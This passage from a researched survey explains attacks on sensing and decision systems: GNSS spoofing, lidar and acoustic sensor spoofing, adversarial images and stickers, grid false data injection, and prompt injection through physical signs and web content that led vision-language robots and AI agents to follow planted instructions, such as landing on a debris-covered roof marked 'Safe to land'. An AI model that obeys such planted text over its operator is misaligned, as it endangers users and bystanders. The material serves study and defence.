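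It is less certain whether spoofing caused the grounding. Three days afterwards, The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) described growing speculation about GPS jamming. The tracking company Pole Star Global later cited evidence that counterfeit signals had fed false positions into the ship's navigation system. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that several independent analyses identified deliberate interference as the likely cause, but that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed it.

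AIS data record what the ship broadcast, but not which instruments the officers were using or why they chose their course. Any crew shown a position 80 kilometres inland would have known that the receiver was wrong. Spoofing could therefore have led the ship onto the shoal only if the displayed position was at some point wrong by a believable amount, or if the crew lost a usable position and misjudged where they were. The erratic track isn't enough to establish which of these happened, so spoofing remains a suspected cause.

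An accidental false position nearly caused the ship Rosco Poplar to run aground in Australia's Great Barrier Reef. One of its three GPS units began to give wrong positions, probably because of an antenna malfunction. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes how the wrong position appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the AIS. Ships normally pass Bond Reef at about 1,500 metres, but the Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres before the pilot noticed that a warning light on the reef was showing red and turned the ship away. *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, from Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, reports that a traffic operator on shore had seen an unusual grounding alert but dismissed it as an error, so nobody warned the crew in time.

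A ship's crew can't tell from a plausible wrong position alone whether the cause is a bad antenna or a spoofer, but the two affect other receivers differently. Only one of the Rosco Poplar's three receivers gave a wrong position, whereas false signals strong enough to affect one would probably have reached the other two and perhaps nearby ships. Comparing the ship's own receivers would therefore have exposed the antenna fault, but it might not expose spoofing.

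### Lidar and radar

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their echoes, and many radars do the same with radio waves. The pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. An echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. The calculation assumes that the returning pulse is the sensor's own and came straight back from the object.

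Fang and colleagues explain how replay defeats a radar. The attacker records the radar's pulse, stores it and sends it back after an extra delay. Every additional 100 billionths of a second makes the object appear 15 metres farther away, so the attacker controls the reported distance by choosing the delay. But a copy can't leave the attacker's equipment before the original arrives, so replay alone can't make an object appear closer than the attacker. To do that, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will send its next pulse and in which direction.

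A lidar can detect a false echo without the driving software registering an obstacle. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2021 survey of attacks and defences, describes an early experiment in which relayed echoes of a wall made a lidar detect two ghost walls. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports adding several patterns of false points to the input of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The patterns had not yet been tailored to the software, and none registered as an obstacle. A real car seven metres away produced many more points across a much wider angle than the attack could.

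In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still considered it difficult to fake an object within five metres of a modern lidar. They considered faking a moving car at medium range more practical, since prediction software could still predict a collision with it.

Attackers can also hide real objects from a lidar by flooding it with strong pulses, so that it records false returns in place of the true echoes. The points that outlined a pedestrian vanish or scatter at random, and the detection software misses the pedestrian. This resembles jamming, except that the lidar continues to map the rest of the scene. Software later in the pipeline may treat the gap as empty road.

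### Spoofing a lidar at 60 km/h

Before 2025, published experiments had attacked lidars from at most 15 metres away, mostly while the target stood still. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested whether an attack from the roadside would work on a car at normal road speeds. They built equipment that found the lidar by its laser light and kept aiming at it as the car approached from 110 metres away. On a private road, a person drove the car past a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The researchers tried to hide the pedestrian from the lidar.

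They tested two lidars in this way. One sent pulses with varying intervals between them, which help the sensor recognize its own echoes. Manufacturers introduced this coding to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks many attacks. To get past it, Sato and colleagues concentrated the attack on the moments when the lidar was scanning the pedestrian. The results at 60 km/h were:

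| Distance from car to pedestrian | Uncoded lidar: attack success | Uncoded lidar: detection without attack | Coded lidar: attack success | Coded lidar: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
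| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The attack on the uncoded lidar hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was about 20 metres away, which is the distance a car at 60 km/h needs to stop once the brakes are on. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

The results for the coded lidar are convincing only at longer range. Beyond 50 metres, the software always detected the pedestrian without an attack and never during one. Between 20 and 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% success rate at that range is no evidence that the attack had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at closer range mainly to their equipment, which failed to pick up some of the lidar's pulses.

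At 60 km/h, they also created a ghost wall, which averaged about 1,000 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. This worked on an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. Newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, which prevents this form of the attack. A ghost wall needs to last only a few scans to make a car brake hard, while a hidden object has to stay hidden longer.

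Self-driving software did not control the car in any of these high-speed tests. Sato and colleagues tested such software separately, on a small vehicle that ran the open-source program Autoware.ai and carried the older lidar. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when there was one. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. The limits of the test site and the risk of damage kept these speeds low.

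The experimenters showed that they could hide a pedestrian at high speed and cause a crash at low speed, but they did not demonstrate a crash at high speed. They think such a crash is very likely feasible. Their tests assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, and they acknowledged that commercial robotaxis might have their own defences.

### Crosstalk and other routes into a lidar

The accidental fault closest to lidar spoofing is crosstalk, in which one lidar picks up another's pulses. Both can create false points or obscure real ones, and a single scan may not be enough to tell them apart. But ordinary lidars are not coordinated with each other, so their interference tends to come and go as their beams sweep past each other, while an attack has to keep affecting the same object as the car moves. Crosstalk is therefore unlikely to keep obscuring one pedestrian and leave the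 rest of the scene intact. Radars can also interfere with each other, and metal barriers can reflect a radar's own signal and create ghost vehicles. These ghosts usually move in step with a real vehicle or stay near the barrier.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, manipulated a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference instead of light. Pulse coding checks the light that enters the sensor, so it may not catch an error that arises later in the electronics. The closest accidental equivalent is stray interference from nearby equipment.

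Lidar spoofing can also affect a robot's estimate of its position, because many robots locate themselves by matching lidar points to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) scored locations by how easily false points would upset this matching, then used the scores to mislead a real robot during a long journey. An attacker can choose the place where the robot is most vulnerable, whereas crosstalk occurs wherever another lidar happens to be.

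### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

The gyroscopes in drones and phones contain a microscopic mass that the chip keeps vibrating. Turning the device pushes the mass sideways, and the chip calculates the speed of rotation from that movement. An accelerometer has a mass on tiny springs and calculates acceleration from how far the mass shifts when the device speeds up or slows down. Both calculations are correct only if the measured movement comes from the device's own motion.

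Sound can break this assumption because each of these structures has a resonant frequency, at which small, regular pushes build up into a large movement. A tone at that frequency can shake the mass while the device stays still. The chip also reads the mass's position only at intervals, so a fast vibration can look slow, just as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. If the mass vibrated 1,001 times a second and the chip took 1,000 readings a second, each reading would come slightly later in the mass's cycle. The readings would trace one smooth movement per second, which later software could easily treat as real.

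The drone attack in Bulusu's example comes from *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), by Son and colleagues. They tested 15 gyroscope models and found seven that resonated in response to sound. They then tried the attack on two drones, one of which crashed in all 20 trials. The speaker was attached to that drone, so the experiment did not show that the attack works from a distance.

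Son and colleagues could disrupt a gyroscope but did not choose its readings. Trippel and colleagues gained more control over accelerometers in *WALNUT* (2017), a study of 20 models. Sound produced false readings in 75% of them and let the experimenters control the output in 65%. In one demonstration, they added steps to a fitness tracker that wasn't moving. Tu and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker could keep a false rotation going in one direction for longer by adjusting the sound during the attack. In 2021, Ji and colleagues used sound against the motion sensors that stabilize camera images. The camera compensated for movement that had not happened, which blurred the image and caused object-recognition software to make mistakes. These laboratory results don't show how often anyone has used sound against a drone or car in service.

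Ordinary vibration is the accidental fault most similar to an acoustic attack on a gyroscope. A drone's motors and propellers constantly shake its sensors, and a damaged propeller or loose mounting can shake them near their resonant frequency. This vibration usually changes with motor speed and moves the frame, so other sensors on the drone respond too. A false rotation that stays the same when the motors speed up, with no matching movement in the camera image or the other instruments, suggests an outside source. A second gyroscope helps only if it resonates at a different frequency, because two of the same model could respond to one tone by reporting similar false rotations.

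## Objects, images and text designed to be misread

With the taped speed-limit sign, the camera worked but the software misread the image. Such software is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. Its settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

Networks that classify images usually tolerate random noise, such as the grain in a dark photograph, but they can fail on a much smaller disturbance that someone has calculated to mislead them.

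### Why a chosen disturbance does more than a random one

Imagine a classifier that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the total, called the score, is above a threshold, the classifier reports a stop sign. For *n* pixels with values *x* and weights *w*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most *e*, an amount too small for a person to notice. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way:

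worst-case shift = *e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Random noise of the same size adds or subtracts *e* at each pixel as if by the toss of a coin. Most of these pushes cancel out. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is:

typical random shift = *e* × √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

With 10,000 pixels, weights of 1 and *e* = 0.01, someone who chooses the direction of each pixel's change can shift the score by as much as 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Changes of the same size in random directions typically shift it by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

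Random noise would lower the score by 5 or more about once in 3.5 million tries, and it would match the attacker's drop of 100 only if all 10,000 coin tosses came out right. Trying patterns at random would never find that combination, but an attacker who knows the weights can work it out from the sign of each weight, which gives the direction of the change.

With equal weights, the advantage is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is a hundredfold for 10,000 inputs, tenfold for 100 and absent for one. An attacker therefore gains far more from this effect with a camera image than with a single altitude reading. The advantage shrinks if a few weights are much larger than the rest.

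Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that worst-case changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it, even when they were as small as the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the overall size of random changes to an image with that of changes chosen by an attacker. An image with *d* pixel values is a point in *d*-dimensional space, where a boundary separates one class from another. The attacker takes the shortest path to the boundary. A random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√*d* of each step leads towards it, so random noise has to be about √*d* times as large to reach it.

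They also considered an attacker with partial control, who can combine *m* randomly chosen directions but no others. In *d* dimensions, this attacker needs a change √(*d*/*m*) times the minimum. With 10,000 dimensions, random noise has to be about 100 times the minimum, but control over 1% of the directions reduces that to 10 times.

### From a simple score to a deep network

A deep network has many layers and doesn't calculate one weighted sum, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the list of weights. The gradient measures how much the network's error would grow if each pixel changed slightly. They moved every pixel by *e* in the direction that would increase the error, which is called the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes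 were large, up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, like a weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against this. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. The measurements showed many pieces between the two, and more in the directions chosen by the fast gradient sign method than in random directions.

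The square-root comparison can still hold, because Fawzi and colleagues' proof doesn't require the whole network to be linear, only that the boundary between classes is nearly flat close to the image. A boundary made of many pieces can be nearly flat, as a tiled floor is. Their estimates closely matched the behaviour of several deep networks, and Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, reported similar agreement for other types of noise. The hundredfold figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of the advantage in deep networks, although the linear explanation of what happens inside them is doubtful.

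Calculating the gradient requires knowledge of the network's internal workings, so an attack that uses it is called a white-box attack. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an image designed to fool one network often fools others with a different structure or different training data. A black-box attacker can therefore design the image on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the real target. Attacks on commercial products usually depend on this transfer, which often fails.

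### Adversarial examples and ordinary error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the errors attackers find in a classifier are the same errors that random noise occasionally causes. They may look like a separate defect because noise fools a classifier so rarely.

Their argument is geometric. Adding different random noise to each of many copies of an image places the copies close to the surface of a sphere centred on the original. If the boundary between classes is flat, it cuts a cap off the sphere, and the classifier misclassifies the copies in that cap. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A boundary that cuts off even 1% of the surface must therefore pass close to the centre, so the classifier also gets some images close to the original wrong.

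For a flat boundary, the distance to the nearest error is:

distance = *σ* × *z*

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise at each pixel, and *z* depends on how often the noise causes an error. For an error rate of 1%, *z* is 2.33. Ford and colleagues considered small colour images with 3,072 values each and noise of strength 0.1. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 units from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 units away, more than 20 times closer.

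Real boundaries are not flat, so the researchers checked the formula on several image classifiers. They measured how much noise it took to cause errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction, although individual images varied. In one case the formula predicted 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159.

They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If noise causes errors at a given rate, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within *σ* × *z* of an error. A defence can raise this limit only by making the classifier more accurate under noise. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so the claim about clean images rests on the experiments.

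If Ford and colleagues are right, it makes sense to study the two kinds of error together, because an attacker finds the nearest of the errors that already exist rather than creating a new weakness. Tests with random noise are also much easier to run than a search for the worst possible input, and they can expose a weak defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had made the classifier more accurate under noise.

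But the same formula shows why reliability under noise gives little protection against an attacker. If engineers reduce the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million, *z* rises only from 2.33 to 4.75, so the nearest error moves from 0.23 to 0.48 units away. A hazard analyst would count this as a ten-thousandfold improvement, but an attacker would only need to make a change about twice as large.

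Some of Ford and colleagues' own results also count against treating deliberately chosen changes and other disturbances as one problem. A network trained to resist small chosen changes to handwritten digits handled random noise no better than before. Similar training made another network worse at handling some natural disturbances. Its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for a network without that training.

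Evidence is mixed on whether training a network with random noise helps it resist attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise reduced the error rate on adversarial digits only from 89.4% to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Ford and colleagues used different images and a different type of noise, and found a moderate benefit. In both studies, networks resisted small, deliberately chosen changes better when they were trained directly against them.

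The argument also covers only small changes spread over a whole image. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, and a sign with a written instruction adds something new to the scene. Neither resembles random noise, so a classifier's error rate under noise is a poor predictor of how it would respond to either.

### From pixels to printed objects

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only part of what the camera records, whereas editing an image file gives control over every pixel. The sign fills more of the image as the car approaches, and the viewing angle changes. Sunlight and shadow alter the colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. A pattern calculated for one photograph can therefore easily stop working in the next.

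Attackers simulate the pattern at different distances, angles and light levels, and choose the version that works best on average. This usually makes the pattern bolder and easier to see, but it doesn't have to be invisible, because drivers may take it for graffiti or wear.

The best-known example is a set of black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed for a stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). The stickers made a road-sign classifier give the researchers' chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

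That classifier only had to name a sign, but a car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in a full street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed whether the stickers would fool a detector. Other researchers soon published attacks designed for detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a sticker with faint dots on the camera instead of altering the objects in front of it.

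*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported attacks that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. It was still unclear whether such attacks would work on most cars or only a few.

### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. Each attack used stickers to keep the car from detecting a sign. One was a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method designed for detectors.

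Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph speed-limit signs (one recognized both), making five pairs of car and sign. Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two publicly available detectors. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairs gave 30 combinations. They drove each car towards each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sunshine. An attack counted as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

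Only two of the 30 combinations ever succeeded. Both worked every time, against the stop sign on the car that recognized both signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar networks. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, didn't work on any of the cars.

Three failures in a row don't prove that a particular car is safe from a particular attack, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three trials in one case out of eight. But 28 such results would be very unlikely if the attacks generally worked as well as their designers had reported. Wang and colleagues estimated that the findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is optimistic because it uses one model to represent every car sold by its brand.

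One reason for the failures may be that the cars keep signs in memory. To test this, Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. They kept it in memory until the car had passed its location, however long that took.

Storing detected signs makes it much harder to hide a sign from the car, because one detection on the approach is enough. Suppose the approach has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack works independently in each stretch with probability *x*. The chance of hiding the sign all the way is *x*^*m*. Memory makes it easier to get the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*.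 With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and adding a false one succeeds 97% of the time.

Earlier studies had usually averaged an attack's success over all the video frames, which ignores memory. Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors against the networks they were designed for, and recalculated the results for a car with memory at 25 to 35 mph:

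| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on real cars | Success averaged over frames | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car that didn't remember signs still resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that failed to recognize the altered stop signs did remember signs. Wang and colleagues couldn't determine why that car was more vulnerable, because its software is secret.

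The low speed may also have helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. The slower car has many more chances to detect the sign and store it, so the formula predicts that hiding attacks would succeed more often at normal speeds than they did on the roof.

Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that making a car detect false signs would be easier than hiding real ones, but they didn't try it on real cars. They estimated that, against unfamiliar networks in a car with memory, the SIB method would succeed 64.2% of the time at creating false signs and 12.4% of the time at hiding real ones. They also didn't test changes that turn one sign into another, like the tape on the 35 mph sign. Memory's effect on those changes would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with the latest.

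A car could compare the signs it detects with a map. Wang and colleagues found 13 brands that offered sign recognition, but 12 of them mentioned only the camera in their websites and manuals. A map would also not help with temporary signs, such as those at roadworks.

### Signs that give orders to robots

Some robots and experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. An operator can tell such a robot to put the fruit in the blue basket, and the model turns the command and the camera image into a plan. This lets the robot handle situations nobody programmed it for, but it also lets anyone who can put up a sign put text into the model's input.

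The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI system processes as part of its work. The model reads the sign correctly but treats the words as an order from someone entitled to give one, or as a true statement about the scene. The attacker may need only words that a person could also read, and doesn't have to calculate a pattern of pixels.

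Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on three tasks in *CHAI*. In the first, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and the sign was on a roof crowded with people. In the second, DriveLM, a driving system, had to decide what a car should do, for example when pedestrians were crossing in front of it. The third used CloudTrack, a drone system that searches for a described vehicle, and the sign made the system mistake an ordinary car for the police car it was looking for.

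They used software to choose the wording and colours of each sign, testing candidates on one set of images and then trying the best on images that it had not used. The results on the new images, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, were:

| Task | GPT-4o: no sign | GPT-4o: with sign | InternVL2.5: no sign | InternVL2.5: with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
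| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The figures measure how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For GPT-4o, the sign caused nearly all of those answers. InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong answer even without the sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points in the driving task. GPT-4o, the better model, was more vulnerable here, which Burbano and colleagues attributed to its greater skill at reading text.

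The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task, on the images used to design the signs, GPT-4o followed a well-worded sign in plain colours 26% of the time and a poorly worded one in carefully chosen colours 6% of the time. It followed signs with both good wording and carefully chosen colours 73% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving task, so people near a sign might not understand it.

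As with stickers, a sign designed for one view didn't work as well in others. Landing signs tailored to a single image succeeded 84% of the time on that image but 48% of the time on new ones. Signs designed for a set of images succeeded 73% of the time on those images and 71% of the time on new ones.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car while another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o wrongly produced an instruction to go ahead in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 93% with a sign beside the path. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the conclusion that the sign suggested it was safe.

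These rates measure commands based on photographs, not crashes. The closest test to a complete system was a flight simulation in which the model chose where a drone landed. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a roof covered in debris had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

Simpler notes are less effective. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, wrote 20 short notes without using software to refine them and placed each on a table in front of a robot arm whose task was to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. Some notes looked like ordinary labels, and others changed the sorting rule, contradicted the command or claimed to come from an operator or a safety system. The researchers gave photographs of the table to three models and recorded the models' plans, but the arm didn't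 move.

Over 1,800 trials with each model, the notes succeeded 29.4% of the time with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.0% with GPT-4o and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that claimed authority or told the robot not to use the correct basket worked on all three.

The notes succeeded more often when the operator gave a more detailed command. With Gemini, the success rate was 21.3% when the operator asked for a fruit in the blue basket and 41.2% when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule.

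In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan mentioned the note. In these cases, the models had detected the conflict between the note and the command and resolved it in favour of the note. Samarakoon and colleagues found that covering all text in the image stopped every attack, but this would also prevent a robot from doing jobs that depend on labels. All the models in their study and in *CHAI* date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

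### Signs that a robot should obey

A robot that ignored every written instruction around it would be dangerous, because many signs are there for safety. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue et al., 2026) gives the example of a sign that tells a car to turn right. The car should obey the sign if it directs traffic around a roadblock, but ignore it if it points to a car park the car doesn't need or if someone put it up to send the car over a cliff.

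The car park sign can accidentally have the same effect as the attack if the model treats words meant for other drivers as an instruction to the car. As with the shadow and its painted copy, the image alone can't show who made the sign or whether the car should obey it.

Chang and colleagues tested seven models with both helpful and misleading signs. The models could read the text well but often used it little when planning. Models with better spatial perception used it more, but were more likely to follow harmful signs than helpful ones. Existing defences tended to make the models ignore useful warnings as well. Chang and colleagues' defence, which separates describing the scene from choosing an action, kept more than 95% of the helpful signs effective and reduced the success of misleading ones to about 3%.

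Their measure of success is looser than those in the other two studies. It counts a misleading sign as successful if the model's plan is closer to the sign's goal than to the user's, even if the plan would not fully achieve the sign's goal. The 3% figure therefore can't be compared directly with the rates for robot arms or drones.

### Instructions planted in web pages and files

AI agents face the same problem with text. When an agent reads a web page, its software adds the page's text to the model's input, alongside the user's request. The model may then act on a planted instruction, such as one to forward the user's emails, as if it came from the user. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page, email, shared document or code file that the agent will read, without needing access to the user's computer or the model.

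In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the AI security company Gray Swan AI described a public competition that produced the largest recent set of measurements. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would redirect an agent. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models.

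These rates are lower than those for robots, but the tests differ too much to show that web agents are safer. The competition's total includes all of the participants' failed attempts, while Burbano and colleagues reported the success of signs they had already refined. The models and tasks also differed.

Some developers test their agents with an automated attacker instead of human volunteers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by Gray Swan that started from 85 recordings of agents working on coding and personal tasks. An attacking model called Shade wrote an instruction to insert in each recording, in a place an outsider could realistically reach, and the model under evaluation continued from there. The report advises caution in comparing models' results because Shade had trained against Claude models and because a recording made with one model can cause odd behaviour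 in another.

A per-attempt success rate can also make an agent look safer than it is, because attackers with access to the same model can test their text in private. They can test patterns on a copy of a car's classifier in the same way. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 140 attempts would give them a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, they would need only eight. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are easier than others and attackers learn from their failures.

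## False data that pass consistency checks

Many systems check their data for consistency before acting on them. A grid control centre compares hundreds of meter readings with each other, and a self-driving car compares its satellite position with its lidar and motion sensors. These checks may catch an attacker who corrupts one source, because the false value disagrees with the rest. A broken sensor usually produces a large residual for the same reason. An attacker who corrupts several sources, however, can choose errors that agree with each other.

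### An error that leaves the residual unchanged

The clearest example comes from power grids. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it calculates the state of the grid from meter readings, a process called state estimation. Operators use the result to predict, for instance, what would happen if a generator broke down. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) described an attack they called false data injection, which could falsify the estimate without setting off the usual alarm. An expanded article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), added attacks that exploit the small errors every estimator tolerates.

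They used a simplified, linear model of the grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities that make up the state, and *e* is the list of meter errors. *H* is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Each row of *H* gives the effect of the state on one meter. A grid has more meters than unknowns, and because meters are slightly inaccurate, no state fits all the readings exactly. The software uses a method called least squares, which finds the estimate *x̂* that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, with more weight on the more accurate meters.

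The software then checks how well the estimate fits. It raises an alarm if

‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ > *τ*

The left side is the residual norm, the square root of the sum of the squared residuals. Engineers set the threshold *τ* so that ordinary meter noise rarely pushes the norm above it.

Suppose an attacker adds false amounts *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of errors in the state. Least squares then gives the estimate *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

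(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The two extra terms cancel, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too. Each altered reading is what that meter would have shown if the state had been *x* + *c*. The check tests whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, and the altered readings fit a wrong one. The attacker can make the error *c* as large as they like.

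A system with three meters illustrates this. The first reads *x*₁, the second reads *x*₂ and the third reads *x*₁ − *x*₂. The true state is (10, 4), the meters are noise-free and equally weighted, and the alarm threshold is 1.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residual norm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | (10, 4, 6) | (10, 4) | 0 | No |
| Accidental +3 on the first meter | (13, 4, 6) | (12, 5) | 1.73 | Yes |
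| Coordinated +3 on the first and third meters | (13, 4, 9) | (13, 4) | 0 | No |

In the accidental case, the estimate (12, 5) predicts readings of 12, 5 and 7. The residuals are 1, −1 and −1, with a norm of √3, or 1.73. In the coordinated case, the attacker has made two readings wrong instead of one, and the estimate of *x*₁ is further from the truth, but every residual is zero.

An error in only one meter always changes the residual. An error that leaves the residual unchanged must have the form (*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₁ − *c*₂). If only the first entry could be nonzero, *c*₂ and *c*₁ − *c*₂ would both be zero, so *c*₁ would be zero too. The same reasoning applies to the second and third meters.

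An error on a single meter can still do a little damage while staying within the tolerance. An error of size *d* on any one of these meters produces a residual norm of *d*/√3, so an error of 1.7 on the first meter gives 0.98 and passes, moving the estimate of *x*₁ by about 1.13. This is a small example of the attacks that Liu and colleagues added in 2011. The threshold limits the harm from these attacks but not from a fully coordinated error.

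### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids, the largest of which has 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker could put a chosen error into one chosen state variable by corrupting only 10 meters. Four meters were enough if the attacker did not need to choose which part of the estimate would be wrong.

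The number is small because most entries of *H* are zero. A meter responds mainly to the buses near it, so a false state that differs from the true one at a single bus changes only a few readings. The attacker has to falsify only those readings and can leave the other thousand or more unchanged.

An attacker needs far fewer meters when they are well chosen. When Liu and colleagues picked meters at random, an attacker who controlled 30% of the meters could find an undetectable error in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on a 118-bus grid. To target one particular state variable with randomly picked meters, the attacker needed around 60 to 70% of them. Four well-chosen meters, less than 0.4% of the total, can be enough. Accidental faults would have to affect the right four meters and produce errors in the right proportions, which practically never happens.

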